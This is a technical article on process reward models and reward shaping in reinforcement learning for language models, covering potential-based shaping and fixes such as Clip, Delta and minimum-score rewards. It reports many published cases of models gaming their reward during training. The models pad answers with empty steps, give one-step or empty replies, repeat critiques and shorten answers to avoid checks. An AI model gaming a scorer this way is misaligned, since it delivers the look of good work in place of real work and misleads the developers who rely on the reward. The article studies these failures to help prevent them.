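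The 2012 result does not cover a bonus merely because it changes over time. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bonus functions for agents in small grid worlds and revise them after short trial runs. They note that these functions lack the potential form and carry no guarantee, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. Even so, revised bonuses raised success from 2.3% to 97.6% on a task that requires finding a key and opening a door. On a task that requires crossing a gap in a wall of lava, average success fell from 64.4% with no bonus to 38.2% with a first-draft bonus, although results varied widely between runs.

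### Potentials that depend on the next step

A PRM scores steps, so it may seem natural to attach the potential to a prefix and a step together. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed this in 2003 under the name look-ahead advice. The reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the step that the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which differs between the steps available at s. Shaped values therefore no longer rank the steps correctly, and the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses.

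Without this correction, a PRM that ranks the steps correctly can make the agent choose the worse one. Suppose a better PRM scores X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5. The shaped values are 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for X and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for Y, and the agent picks Y because the PRM scores X higher. Adding the potentials back restores the original values of 0.6 and 0.5. A language model samples from its own probabilities and has no list of values to correct, so applying the correction would require the PRM's scores at every step, even after training.

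There is an easier fix for text. The next prefix already contains the step, so the developer can use the step's score as the ordinary potential of that prefix. The model then receives 0.9 when it reaches the prefix after X and loses it later. Look-ahead advice leaves out the initial 0.9, so its totals are unequal.

In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any advice into a potential. The agent learns a second value function Φ, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once Φ converges, Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′), so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. They argued that starting Φ at zero left the optimal policy unchanged without any correction.

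Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong. The term to add back is the current potential, Φ_t, not the initial one, so an initial potential of zero handles only the first step the agent ever takes.

If the method worked, a developer could also use it to make any reward harmless, including the one that sent the bicycle round in circles. For the PRM in the example, though, the method would learn a potential whose differences reproduce the original scores of 0.2 per filler step, so twenty filler steps would still earn 4.

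Behboudian and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that gave 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs the agent did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but with the right correction it did. With good advice, though, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potential of an advised action becomes more and more negative during training, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards added. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence the agent's choices with a weight that shrinks to zero.

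### Differences that cover only part of a response

Other methods use the theorem as an analogy. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. To check whether a tool call helped, it has the model answer just before the call and again after reasoning about the result. Each answer scores +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the tool reward is the second score minus the first.

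Feng and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping with γ = 1, where the potential of a prefix is the score of the answer the model would give at that point. They call it "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO standardises the reward over whole responses and because the trial answer only approximates the value of the prefix. The second reason is not really an obstacle, because a potential need not be accurate.

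A more serious gap is that the differences cover only the stretch around the tool call. The potential subtracted at the start of that stretch depends on a prefix that includes the model's own earlier reasoning, so the model can influence it. Suppose two responses both end with the correct answer, but the model's answer before the call was already correct in the first and wrong in the second. The tool reward is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. With TACO's weights of 1 for the final answer and 0.15 for the tool reward, the totals before any standardisation are 1.0 and 1.3, so the model gets a higher reward for reasoning badly before the call and recovering afterwards.

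Rewarding the earlier stretch as well would close the gap. If the model received the score of its first answer on reaching the tool call, the two rewards would add up to the score of its second answer, which is nearly the same as the outcome reward. TACO also switches the tool reward off when a call turns a right answer into a wrong one, and leaves the penalty to the outcome reward. So the tool reward, like the bicycle's, adds reward for gains but never subtracts it for losses.

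These incentives are weak at a weight of 0.15, and the reported results are good. TACO averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable agent, and its responses became shorter during training. The subtraction seems to matter, because when Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, the average on a subset of five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. The model could raise the sum by writing its answer early, before the first test, whereas the difference cancels whatever the two answers share.

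## What happens when step scores are added to the outcome reward?

The more direct way to use a PRM is to add every step's score to the response's outcome reward, without taking differences. Most PRMs output a number between 0 and 1, so even a bad step adds to the total.

In the example with two openings, this sum makes the wrong opening optimal, by 1.4 to 1.1, just as leaving the final potential nonzero did. Each filler step now also adds 0.2, so twenty of them add 4.0. A wrong answer after Y and twenty filler steps gives a total of 4.9, while a correct answer straight after Y gives 1.9. Without a length limit there is no optimal policy, because another filler step always adds another 0.2.

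Giving the outcome more weight can make X score higher than Y, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add filler. If a correct answer earns more than 4, X's lead of 0.1 in success rate outweighs Y's lead of 0.4 in PRM score. But a filler step that leaves the success rate unchanged still adds 0.2, however much a correct answer earns. If a correct answer earns 5, a filler step lowers the expected total reward only if it reduces the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points, for instance because the model runs out of room.

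### What a small model learned from PRM scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reward to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy and trains a second network to supply the baseline. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, each step earned its PRM score, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.1. The PRM learned from hard labels derived from a larger model's eight attempts to finish each partial solution.

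Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in the MATH benchmark when it always chose the most probable next token. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.58%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after the first epoch (one pass through the training problems) and then fell further. Responses became much longer and had many more steps.

One sample response shows that the model had learned to write steps that scored highly but contained no mathematics. The task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The response began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps shrank to a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or to an emoji. The whole response had a return of 146.42. A correct answer could account for at most 5 of that,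 and no step can score above 1, so the response must have had at least 142 steps.

The PRM scored the one-word steps between 0.12 and 0.20, so it did rate them as probably wrong. Adding them still raised the total reward, because even these low scores were positive. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the PRM failed to recognise meaningless steps as poor is therefore only partly right. The high scores for the empty opening steps may not be errors either. A step like "Find known numbers" is labelled "correct" because a larger model can still solve the problem after it.

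Bias in the training data pushes scores up further. One wrong step makes a solution wrong even if every other step is correct, so steps are labeled positive far more often than whole solutions are. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) documents this imbalance in PRM800K and argues that PRMs therefore give flawed steps too much reward.

The KL penalty didn't prevent the padding. If a policy always writes a step to which the reference model gives probability p, the penalty for that step is β × ln(1/p). With β at 0.1, a step's score of 0.9 exceeds its penalty unless p is below about 1 in 8,000. For an emoji that scores 0.20, p must be at least 0.14, but the reference model probably does give another one-word step a high probability after dozens of them.

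To confirm that the reward itself favoured padding, Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by hand and compared the returns of the padded versions with that of the original. One version added nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the solution, another repeated a step from the middle, and a third repeated the final sentence. When the PRM scores were summed, the first two versions received far higher returns than the original. Because the solution was otherwise unchanged, better reasoning cannot explain the higher returns.

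### Padding in later experiments

Agents with tools can also pad, by taking more turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents trained with GRPO to edit video, using an outcome reward and a judge's score for each turn. After the thirtieth update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Padding made these agents fail more often. In the evaluation, 44.1% of their attempts hit the limit before the agent delivered a result, compared with 0.3% for agents trained on the outcome reward alone.

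Lowering the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. On three of the four task types, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome-only training. On the fourth, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. Once the weight is zero, the process reward no longer affects which policy is optimal, but it has already affected the policy from which the rest of training starts.

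A model can also raise its process reward by repeating something other than reasoning steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques of other models' answers, with a process reward for resembling human critiques. The first version of this reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model wrote too many critiques. The second version also took account of superfluous points. After long training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and again the process reward rose while the outcome reward declined. The fix was to instruct the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

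Without an outcome reward, the same thing happens faster. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only the scores from two kinds of PRM as the reward. The reward climbed quickly, the responses became long and almost entirely repetitive, and accuracy fell.

### Length penalties, averages and ceilings

An obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty c from the score of every step. Padding then stops raising the return once c exceeds the score of the best available padding. In the sample response, empty steps scored up to 0.98, and a penalty that high would give nearly every useful step a negative net reward too. Gao and colleagues call their penalty constant, but their formula multiplies c by the step number, so the penalty grows with each step. With c at 0.01, a padding step that scores 0.9 would still raise the return until the ninetieth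 step. In their tests, solutions padded with nonsense or a repeated middle step got much higher returns than the original, despite the length penalty.

Another remedy is to divide the sum by the number of steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, averages step scores so that a longer attempt gets no extra reward just for having more steps. An average can't exceed 1, but padding still raises it if the padding scores above the current average. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of the solution often enough, the averaged reward also favoured the padded version. Averaging doesn't help with the choice of opening either, since Y still gets 0.9 and X 0.5.

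A model can also raise an average by splitting its correct steps into smaller ones. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on 0.4 times the share of steps that a PRM marked correct, plus 0.6 times the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. They did not use the true answers, so the second term was not a real outcome reward. The model learned to break simple operations into many sub-steps. One problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with additions spelled out as several intermediate calculations. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%. This adds only about 0.01 to the reward, yet the design did worst of the four they compared.

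They also saw the reverse when each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps. The model put its entire solution into a single step, which earned the full 1. An all-correct solution would earn a total of 1 at any length, so the incentive to use one step came from standardising the individual step rewards across the group. Both patterns are common enough that Liu and colleagues list them together in their survey. Models add many correct but unnecessary steps or use extremely few, and accuracy does not improve.

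A reward can also count each achievement only once. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) listed five milestones for a single competition problem and had a language model check which ones a response had reached. Each milestone is worth between 0.05 and 0.25, with at most 0.6 for all of them together, and a response with a correct final answer scores 1 regardless of milestones. Clay and colleagues warn that policies often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and they subtract 0.3 when a response goes in circles without reaching the answer. Their formula already gives no credit for repeating a milestone, so the penalty is a second safeguard.

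Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on the problem from 3.9% to 92.2%, while training on correctness alone raised it to 10.2%. The result shows that dense positive rewards need not lead to padding, but it required a checklist for one known problem. The ceiling also doesn't guarantee the right optimum for a less capable model. For example, a policy that is right 60% of the time and otherwise reaches no milestone earns 0.6 on average, less than the 0.8 earned by a policy that is right half the time and otherwise reaches all five.

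### Clip

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that work with an ordinary PRM. The first, Clip, replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. A step that scores at least η earns nothing, and any other step loses the difference. If η is 0.5 in the example, both openings earn 0 and each filler step earns −0.3, so the optimal policy opens with X and adds no filler.

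In general, Clip favours responses with few steps, none of them below the threshold η. Padding can never raise the return, but padding that scores above η doesn't lower it either. The empty steps from the sample response would not lower the return at any threshold up to 0.93.

A high threshold brings back the original problem with the openings. With η at 0.9, X loses 0.4 and Y loses nothing, so at equal weights Y has the higher total reward, 0.5 to 0.2. If a correct answer is worth 5, X has the higher total, 2.6 to 2.5. Clip can also discourage useful steps that the PRM scores low. Suppose a step scores 0.3 below the threshold but raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth 5, the step adds 0.25 to the expected outcome reward but brings a penalty of 0.3, so the optimal policy leaves it out.

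*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a similar penalty to protect another process reward. A language model judges parts of an agent's workflow, including whether the agent made repeated attempts to fix a fault, and the agent could get credit for this by running the same test command several times. Automatic checks therefore give each tool call −1 if it matches a known trick, such as a repeated command or one that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't gain reward from these checks by making more calls. But the checks catch only known tricks, whereas Clip applies to any step with a low score.

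### Delta

The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except at the last two steps. If a response's K steps have scores c₁ to c_K, each step k before the second-to-last earns c_k − c_(k+1), the second-to-last earns its whole score, c_(K−1), and the last earns only the correctness reward. In a response of two or more steps, the process rewards telescope to c₁, which is at most 1, so adding more steps can't raise the total.

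Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but its reward for step k subtracts the next step's score, c_(k+1), which depends on the model's next choice. A potential-based reward would subtract the previous score, c_(k−1), which is already fixed when the model chooses step k. Gao and colleagues prove that Delta's process rewards from step k onward add up to c_k. Every step before the last therefore gets credit for its own PRM score plus the correctness reward, while the last step gets credit for correctness only.

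Delta therefore bounds the return without preserving the optimum. The reward of step k − 1 is c_(k−1) − c_k, so a high score for step k lowers the reward of the step before it by the same amount. If the update for step k counted this loss, it would cancel the gain. But the return-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, even though under Delta step k influences one of them. (The first step has no predecessor, so its score stays in the total on any accounting.)

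Delta is the look-ahead advice described in the previous section, but without its correction. Each step's potential is the negative of its PRM score. The correction would subtract c_k from the credit of step k, leaving only correctness.

In the example with equal weights, X again gets 1.1 and Y gets 1.4, so Delta picks Y. When a correct answer is worth 5, as in the experiments, X gets 3.5 and Y gets 3.4, so Delta picks X. The choice here depends on the weight on correctness, which would have to be larger for Delta to pick X if the openings were closer in success rate.

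With that weight, the model still has an incentive to delay the answer. After opening with X, it gets a credit of 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 for writing a filler step and 3.0 for answering at once. The same comparison applies after each filler step, so the updates keep favouring another one, even though the total for the response doesn't grow. The tests with padded solutions could not detect this because they compared the returns of whole responses. Delta did not cause a collapse in training, and it isn't clear why this incentive did no visible damage.

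Applying Clip first and then Delta removes it. Each step before the last then gets credit for correctness plus its own clipped score, which is never positive. With η at 0.5, filler after X gets 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7, less than the 3.0 for answering. Delta is still useful here, because under Clip alone every later low score also reduces an early step's credit.

### How much the repairs gained

The table shows MATH accuracy for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct after five epochs of training. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable token, and "sampled" means it drew each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.

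| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both repairs prevented the collapse. Standardising the PRM scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse. Greedy accuracy fell from 29.66% after two epochs to 12.36% after five.

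The gain over training without a PRM is much smaller. In greedy accuracy, Clip alone did slightly worse than correctness alone, Delta did 0.10 points better, and the two together did 0.86 points better. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of problems alone. Gao and colleagues report only one figure for each method, so their results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

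Their results on five other models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, make a small benefit more likely. Compared with correctness alone, Clip and Delta together changed these models' greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.68 points. Sampled accuracy rose on all six models, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in sixteen attempts changed by only −0.2 to +0.4 points. The process reward seems mainly to have made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

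## What do policies learn when step scores are the main reward?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, at least five times as much as any single step. Other teams train with no outcome reward, or use one on only a small share of problems. Correct answers cost money to collect, and many tasks have no answer that a program can check.

Without an outcome reward, the equal-totals condition would leave every policy optimal, so a process reward can train a policy by itself only if it favours some responses over others. The optimal policy then depends on what the PRM measures and how the developer combines the step scores into a return.

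### Rating a response by its worst step

Developers also use PRMs to pick the best of several finished solutions. They often rate each solution by its lowest step score, since a single wrong step can ruin an argument, whereas training usually adds the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the adding for most of the reward hacking with PRMs and use the minimum in training as well. Their method, PURE, maximises the expected value of

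min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n),

where r₁ to r_n are the PRM scores of a response's steps. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum as its return-to-go. Later steps get zero, because they did not affect the minimum.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the summation and change the scores that go into it. Each score r_i becomes

r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)].

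The weights on the step scores add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As T approaches zero, that weight approaches 1 and the others approach zero, so the weighted sum approaches the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues tried T values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose 0.1.

In the example with two openings, the change has these effects on the process reward.

| Response | Sum of scores | Minimum score |
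|---|---|---|
| X, no filler | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X, twenty filler steps | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Y, no filler | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y, twenty filler steps | 4.9 | 0.2 |

Taking the minimum step score removes the reward for filler, because an extra step can never raise a minimum. It doesn't change the PRM's preference for opening Y, which still scores 0.9 against 0.5 for X. Adding an outcome reward of equal weight only narrows the gap, to 1.4 against 1.1.

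With T at 0.1, the total is a weighted average that only approximates the minimum step score, so enough padding can still raise it. If one step scores 0.5, adding a hundred steps that each score 0.98 raises the total from 0.5 to about 0.72. The incentive to pad is much smaller than under plain addition, where the same steps would add 98.

The return-to-go has a flaw similar to Delta's. After Y, a filler step that scores 0.2 becomes the new worst step and gets a credit of 0.2, while an immediate answer comes after the worst step and gets 0. The drop from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the credit for the opening, not for the filler, so the updates after Y favour filler even though filler lowers the objective. Cheng and colleagues' PRM reduces this problem because it gives negative scores to steps that look wrong, so a wrong step that becomes the new minimum gets negative credit.

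One training example from Cheng and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule matters. The response had three planning steps, which scored between 0.75 and 0.99, followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. When the scores were summed, the planning steps had returns-to-go of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps had negative ones. Even a solution step that scored 0.90 had a return-to-go of −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. An update using these returns makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. With the transformed scores (T = 1), all nine steps had negative returns-to-go, the lowest at the first wrong step.

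### Results with few or no correct answers

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. In some runs the PRM supplied the only reward, and in others the only reward was 1 for a correct answer. A third set of runs used the PRM on every problem and added the outcome reward on a random tenth of them. The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K and was good for its time, averaging 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels.

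When step scores were summed, training collapsed at about step 25, whether or not a tenth of the problems had outcome rewards. By step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. *Logs of PURE*, the team's training record, reports that the average kept falling after that.

With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in per cent.

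| Model | Before training | PRM only | Outcome reward only | PRM + answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with a PRM alone worked about as well as training with a full set of correct answers, and the runs with a PRM needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But these figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint. In the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, too, the process reward rose at about step 270 while the share of correct answers, which the team recorded but did not use for training, fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

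The combined reward's average of 53.3 also overstates its advantage, because most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined reward reached 82.5% on that set, while the PRM and the outcome reward each reached 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks the three are practically tied, with averages of 46.0 for the combination, 45.4 for the PRM and 45.3 for the outcome reward. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because the combination beat the outcome reward on four benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

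*Linking Process to Outcome* compared similar methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B across six benchmarks. Without correct answers, PURE averaged 42.2% and an ordinary PRM averaged 36.9%. Training on the outcome reward alone averaged 43.7%, and PURE with correct answers as well reached 46.7%. These results support the claim that using the minimum step score works better than the usual way of using a PRM, and they make combining a PRM with the outcome reward look useful again. They do not support the claim that a PRM alone works better than the outcome reward.

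### Three exploits and their causes

Cheng and colleagues sorted the hacked responses into three types. In the first, the model plans but never solves the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps recommending identities to apply and terms to combine. In the last step, it said to add the results, but it never calculated anything. Summing the step scores caused this by widening the gap between planning steps, which usually score well, and solution steps, which can be wrong.

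The second type is a response with only one step. The PRM treats a blank line as the boundary between steps. The model learned to stop writing blank lines, so a long solution counted as a single step. In the published example, the solution gives the length of a triangle's median as √545, but the correct length is 30.

Cheng and colleagues trace the one-step solutions to the baseline. They first subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from the reward of every step, so a response with more steps lost more. Suppose every response has a total process reward of 0.5 and the others have five steps each, which makes the baseline 0.1 per step. The first step of a one-step response then gets a credit of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while the first step of a ten-step response gets 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5. Cheng and colleagues solved the problem with a baseline that does not depend on the number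 of steps. Rahman and colleagues' models also put whole solutions into one step, because of how the training algorithm processed the step rewards.

In the third type, the model gives an empty reply or a useless phrase such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Every PRM-only run ended this way if it went on long enough. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't take into account that nothing follows. They consider the exploit inevitable with this kind of PRM.

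That explanation is incomplete. It would fit a PRM that estimates the chance of success, since a solution might still follow a blank opening. But this PRM was trained to judge whether steps are correct, and a reply with no mathematics contains no mathematical mistakes, even when it is known to be finished. Using the minimum step score as the reward makes this worse, because each further step of a real solution can lower the reward but never raise it, so the safest response is a very short one. With the same PRM, summing the step scores rewards long responses instead.

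The KL penalty offered little protection because its weight was only 0.001. Under the formula for the optimal policy, if one response's return is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e^100, or about 10^43. The optimal policy can therefore put most of its probability on a response that the reference model would almost never write.

### Repetition that the answer checker accepted

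A different failure occurred even though some of the problems had outcome rewards. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward and doubled the process part. For the first 360 steps, long, repetitive responses appeared only among the wrong answers. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept some of these responses because they contained the correct answer. By step 365, accuracy and rewards had dropped sharply, and the responses kept getting longer and more repetitive until about step 380.

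Cheng and colleagues conclude that the accepted responses caused the collapse by rewarding repetition. They gave such responses a reward of 0 whenever a program detected repeated text, but this helped little because the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program could not detect.

The timing fits their explanation, but it also fits the reverse, in which the model was already breaking down and some of its repetitive responses happened to contain the right answer. The failed repair doesn't rule out either explanation. Either way, an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer does not discourage repetition, and the PRM's training data contained no repetitive text of this kind.

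### Two PRMs, two different results

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against two publicly available PRMs, with the process reward as the only reward. They used GRPO and problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the probability of success after each step, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole response. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The responses became elaborate, but their reasoning was wrong.

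To find out how much of the increase came from style, they took the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest, which were not used in training, and had a language model reword them without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and it fell to 0.472 after the rewording. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but this cannot mean that the content was correct, because accuracy on the training problems changed so little. They do not report how rewording affects the scores of the untrained model's solutions, which would show how much of the drop in score comes from rewording itself. That effect is probably small, because rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. A test on ordinary text can evidently miss stylistic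 weaknesses that reinforcement learning exposes, even though a drop this small would normally count as evidence that a PRM ignores style.

The second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, locates the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model's entire response to every problem was now "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake. In the example with two openings, that sentence alone would get 1.0, which is higher than the score for X and the 0.9 for Y.

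Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A model of this size can almost never solve an AIME problem, so it had little chance of raising its reward except by exploiting the PRM. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems and models that were better at mathematics, and their models improved considerably before reward hacking began.

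### The same policies under different labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much the labels behind a PRM affect the exploit. It compares two PRMs built from the same language model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other learned from a language model's judgements of where the first mistake occurred. To get these judgements, the team placed a plus or minus sign after each step to mark a possible first mistake, then measured the probability that the language model assigned to those signs. Judging about 13 solutions together made the judgements more reliable. The PRM then learned to choose the positions to which the language model gave the highest probability.

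Three models were trained with PURE's code, with three runs for each combination of model and reward. The table shows the results when the process reward model (PRM) supplied the only reward.

| Model | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Empty replies, before iteration 50 | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty replies, after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
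| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies, from about iteration 30 | One correct opening step, from about iteration 100 |

The PRM trained on human labels gave an empty reply a score of about 0.65. The model exploited the other PRM less crudely. When asked for a coefficient of a parabola through two given points, it wrote one sentence proposing to start from those points, then stopped. That sentence scored 0.98, and other openings of this kind scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

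The PRM without labels beat the outcome reward on both mathematics models, averaging 47.3% against 43.2% over three benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 54.3% against 52.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These runs contradict Cheng and colleagues' view that hacking is inevitable with a PRM alone, at least for training of this length.

The mathematics models avoided the exploit of stopping after one sentence, but this does not show that the reward has a safe optimum. A PRM gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it. If a lone opening sentence from Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.98, the same sentence from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scores 0.98. For either model, it would beat any full solution whose worst step scores lower. The mathematics models probably avoided the exploit because they rarely stop that early, so training had few chances to reinforce it.

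Gadetsky and colleagues separated the effect of the labels from that of the training method by training a third PRM with ordinary supervision on labels produced by the PRM without human labels. With this third PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty replies and instead put its complete solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to affect which exploit appears more than the training method does, though the test covers only one policy.

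Gadetsky and colleagues group the long single step with the lone opening sentence because both consist of one step. The lone sentence never answers the user's question, but the published example of a long single step reaches the correct answer, so that exploit may do little harm to accuracy. Both exploits appeared with PURE's code, which already contains the corrected baseline, so the baseline cannot be the only cause of one-step responses. Taking the minimum of the step scores also favours them.

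Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems did not reliably prevent or delay reward hacking. With the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started reward hacking earlier when outcome rewards were added. Cheng and colleagues, however, had found that the same addition was enough to keep training stable.

The addition may be unreliable because it is small. Nothing in a problem indicates whether its answer will count, so a reward of 1 for correct answers on a tenth of the problems adds 0.1 on average. An empty reply that scores 0.65 then beats even a correct solution, unless the solution's worst step scores above 0.55. Whether the optimum is a real solution or an empty reply therefore depends on the PRM's scores, and the two teams used different PRMs.

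### An agent trained on estimates of success

PRMs for agents can fail in the same way. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM estimates how likely the agent is to succeed after a given action. To train it, Choudhury had the agent attempt the tasks many times and grouped the attempts in which it took the same action in the same situation. The PRM learned to predict the average result in each group, with later rewards discounted.

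The agent learned to choose actions that a process reward model (PRM) scored highly, while a KL penalty kept it close to the policy that had produced the PRM's training attempts. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the success rate rose to 82%. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall and reached 70%, while the process reward on held-out data kept rising.

This method estimates success separately for each action and never adds the estimates up, so taking more turns does not by itself earn more reward. If the estimates were correct, choosing the action with the highest estimate would improve the policy, so the decline must come from errors in the estimates. Choudhury suggests two sources of error: the PRM had too few attempts to learn from, and the policy moved on to situations the PRM was not trained on.

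Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not expose the problem. Disagreement between their scores could have served as a warning, but all the scores kept rising. The PRMs may have made similar mistakes because none had been trained on the new policy's behaviour. Retraining the PRM on attempts by the latest policy worked better. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

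### Which exploits would survive a perfect scorer?

The exploits differ in whether a more accurate PRM would remove them.

| What the PRM is meant to measure | How the scores become a reward | What the policy did | Would perfect scores prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | Sum | Planned without solving | No |
| Step correctness | Minimum | Wrote one harmless sentence or nothing | No |
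| Chance of success | Score of the last step | Wrote elaborate wrong solutions | Yes |
| Chance of success | Score of each action | Failed more tasks | Yes, if they stay accurate as the policy changes |

When the reward measures step correctness, the problem is what the developer chose to reward. A plan and an opening sentence are both correct, even if the response stops there. A strict judge might reject "Happy Birthday" as irrelevant, but it would have to accept a sensible first step. A more accurate judge could even strengthen the incentive to stop after that step, because a perfect judge would catch every mistake in a long solution. Removing the exploit requires a reward that depends on whether the response finishes the task.

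The same thing happens outside mathematics. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that answered biomedical questions and lost reward when a checker found that its claims contradicted the evidence. Its answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters on average, since fewer claims leave less to contradict. A penalty for very short answers brought the length back to 216, but 98% of the responses then skipped the search for evidence. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the model could still avoid contradiction penalties by saying less, and its answers shrank again, to 141 characters.

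When step scores estimate the chance of success, the objective itself is sound. A perfect estimate for a finished response is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, which is the outcome reward. But the estimate must account for the response being over. A capable model might succeed 90% of the time when it continues from a good opening, but a policy that stops there has no chance of success.

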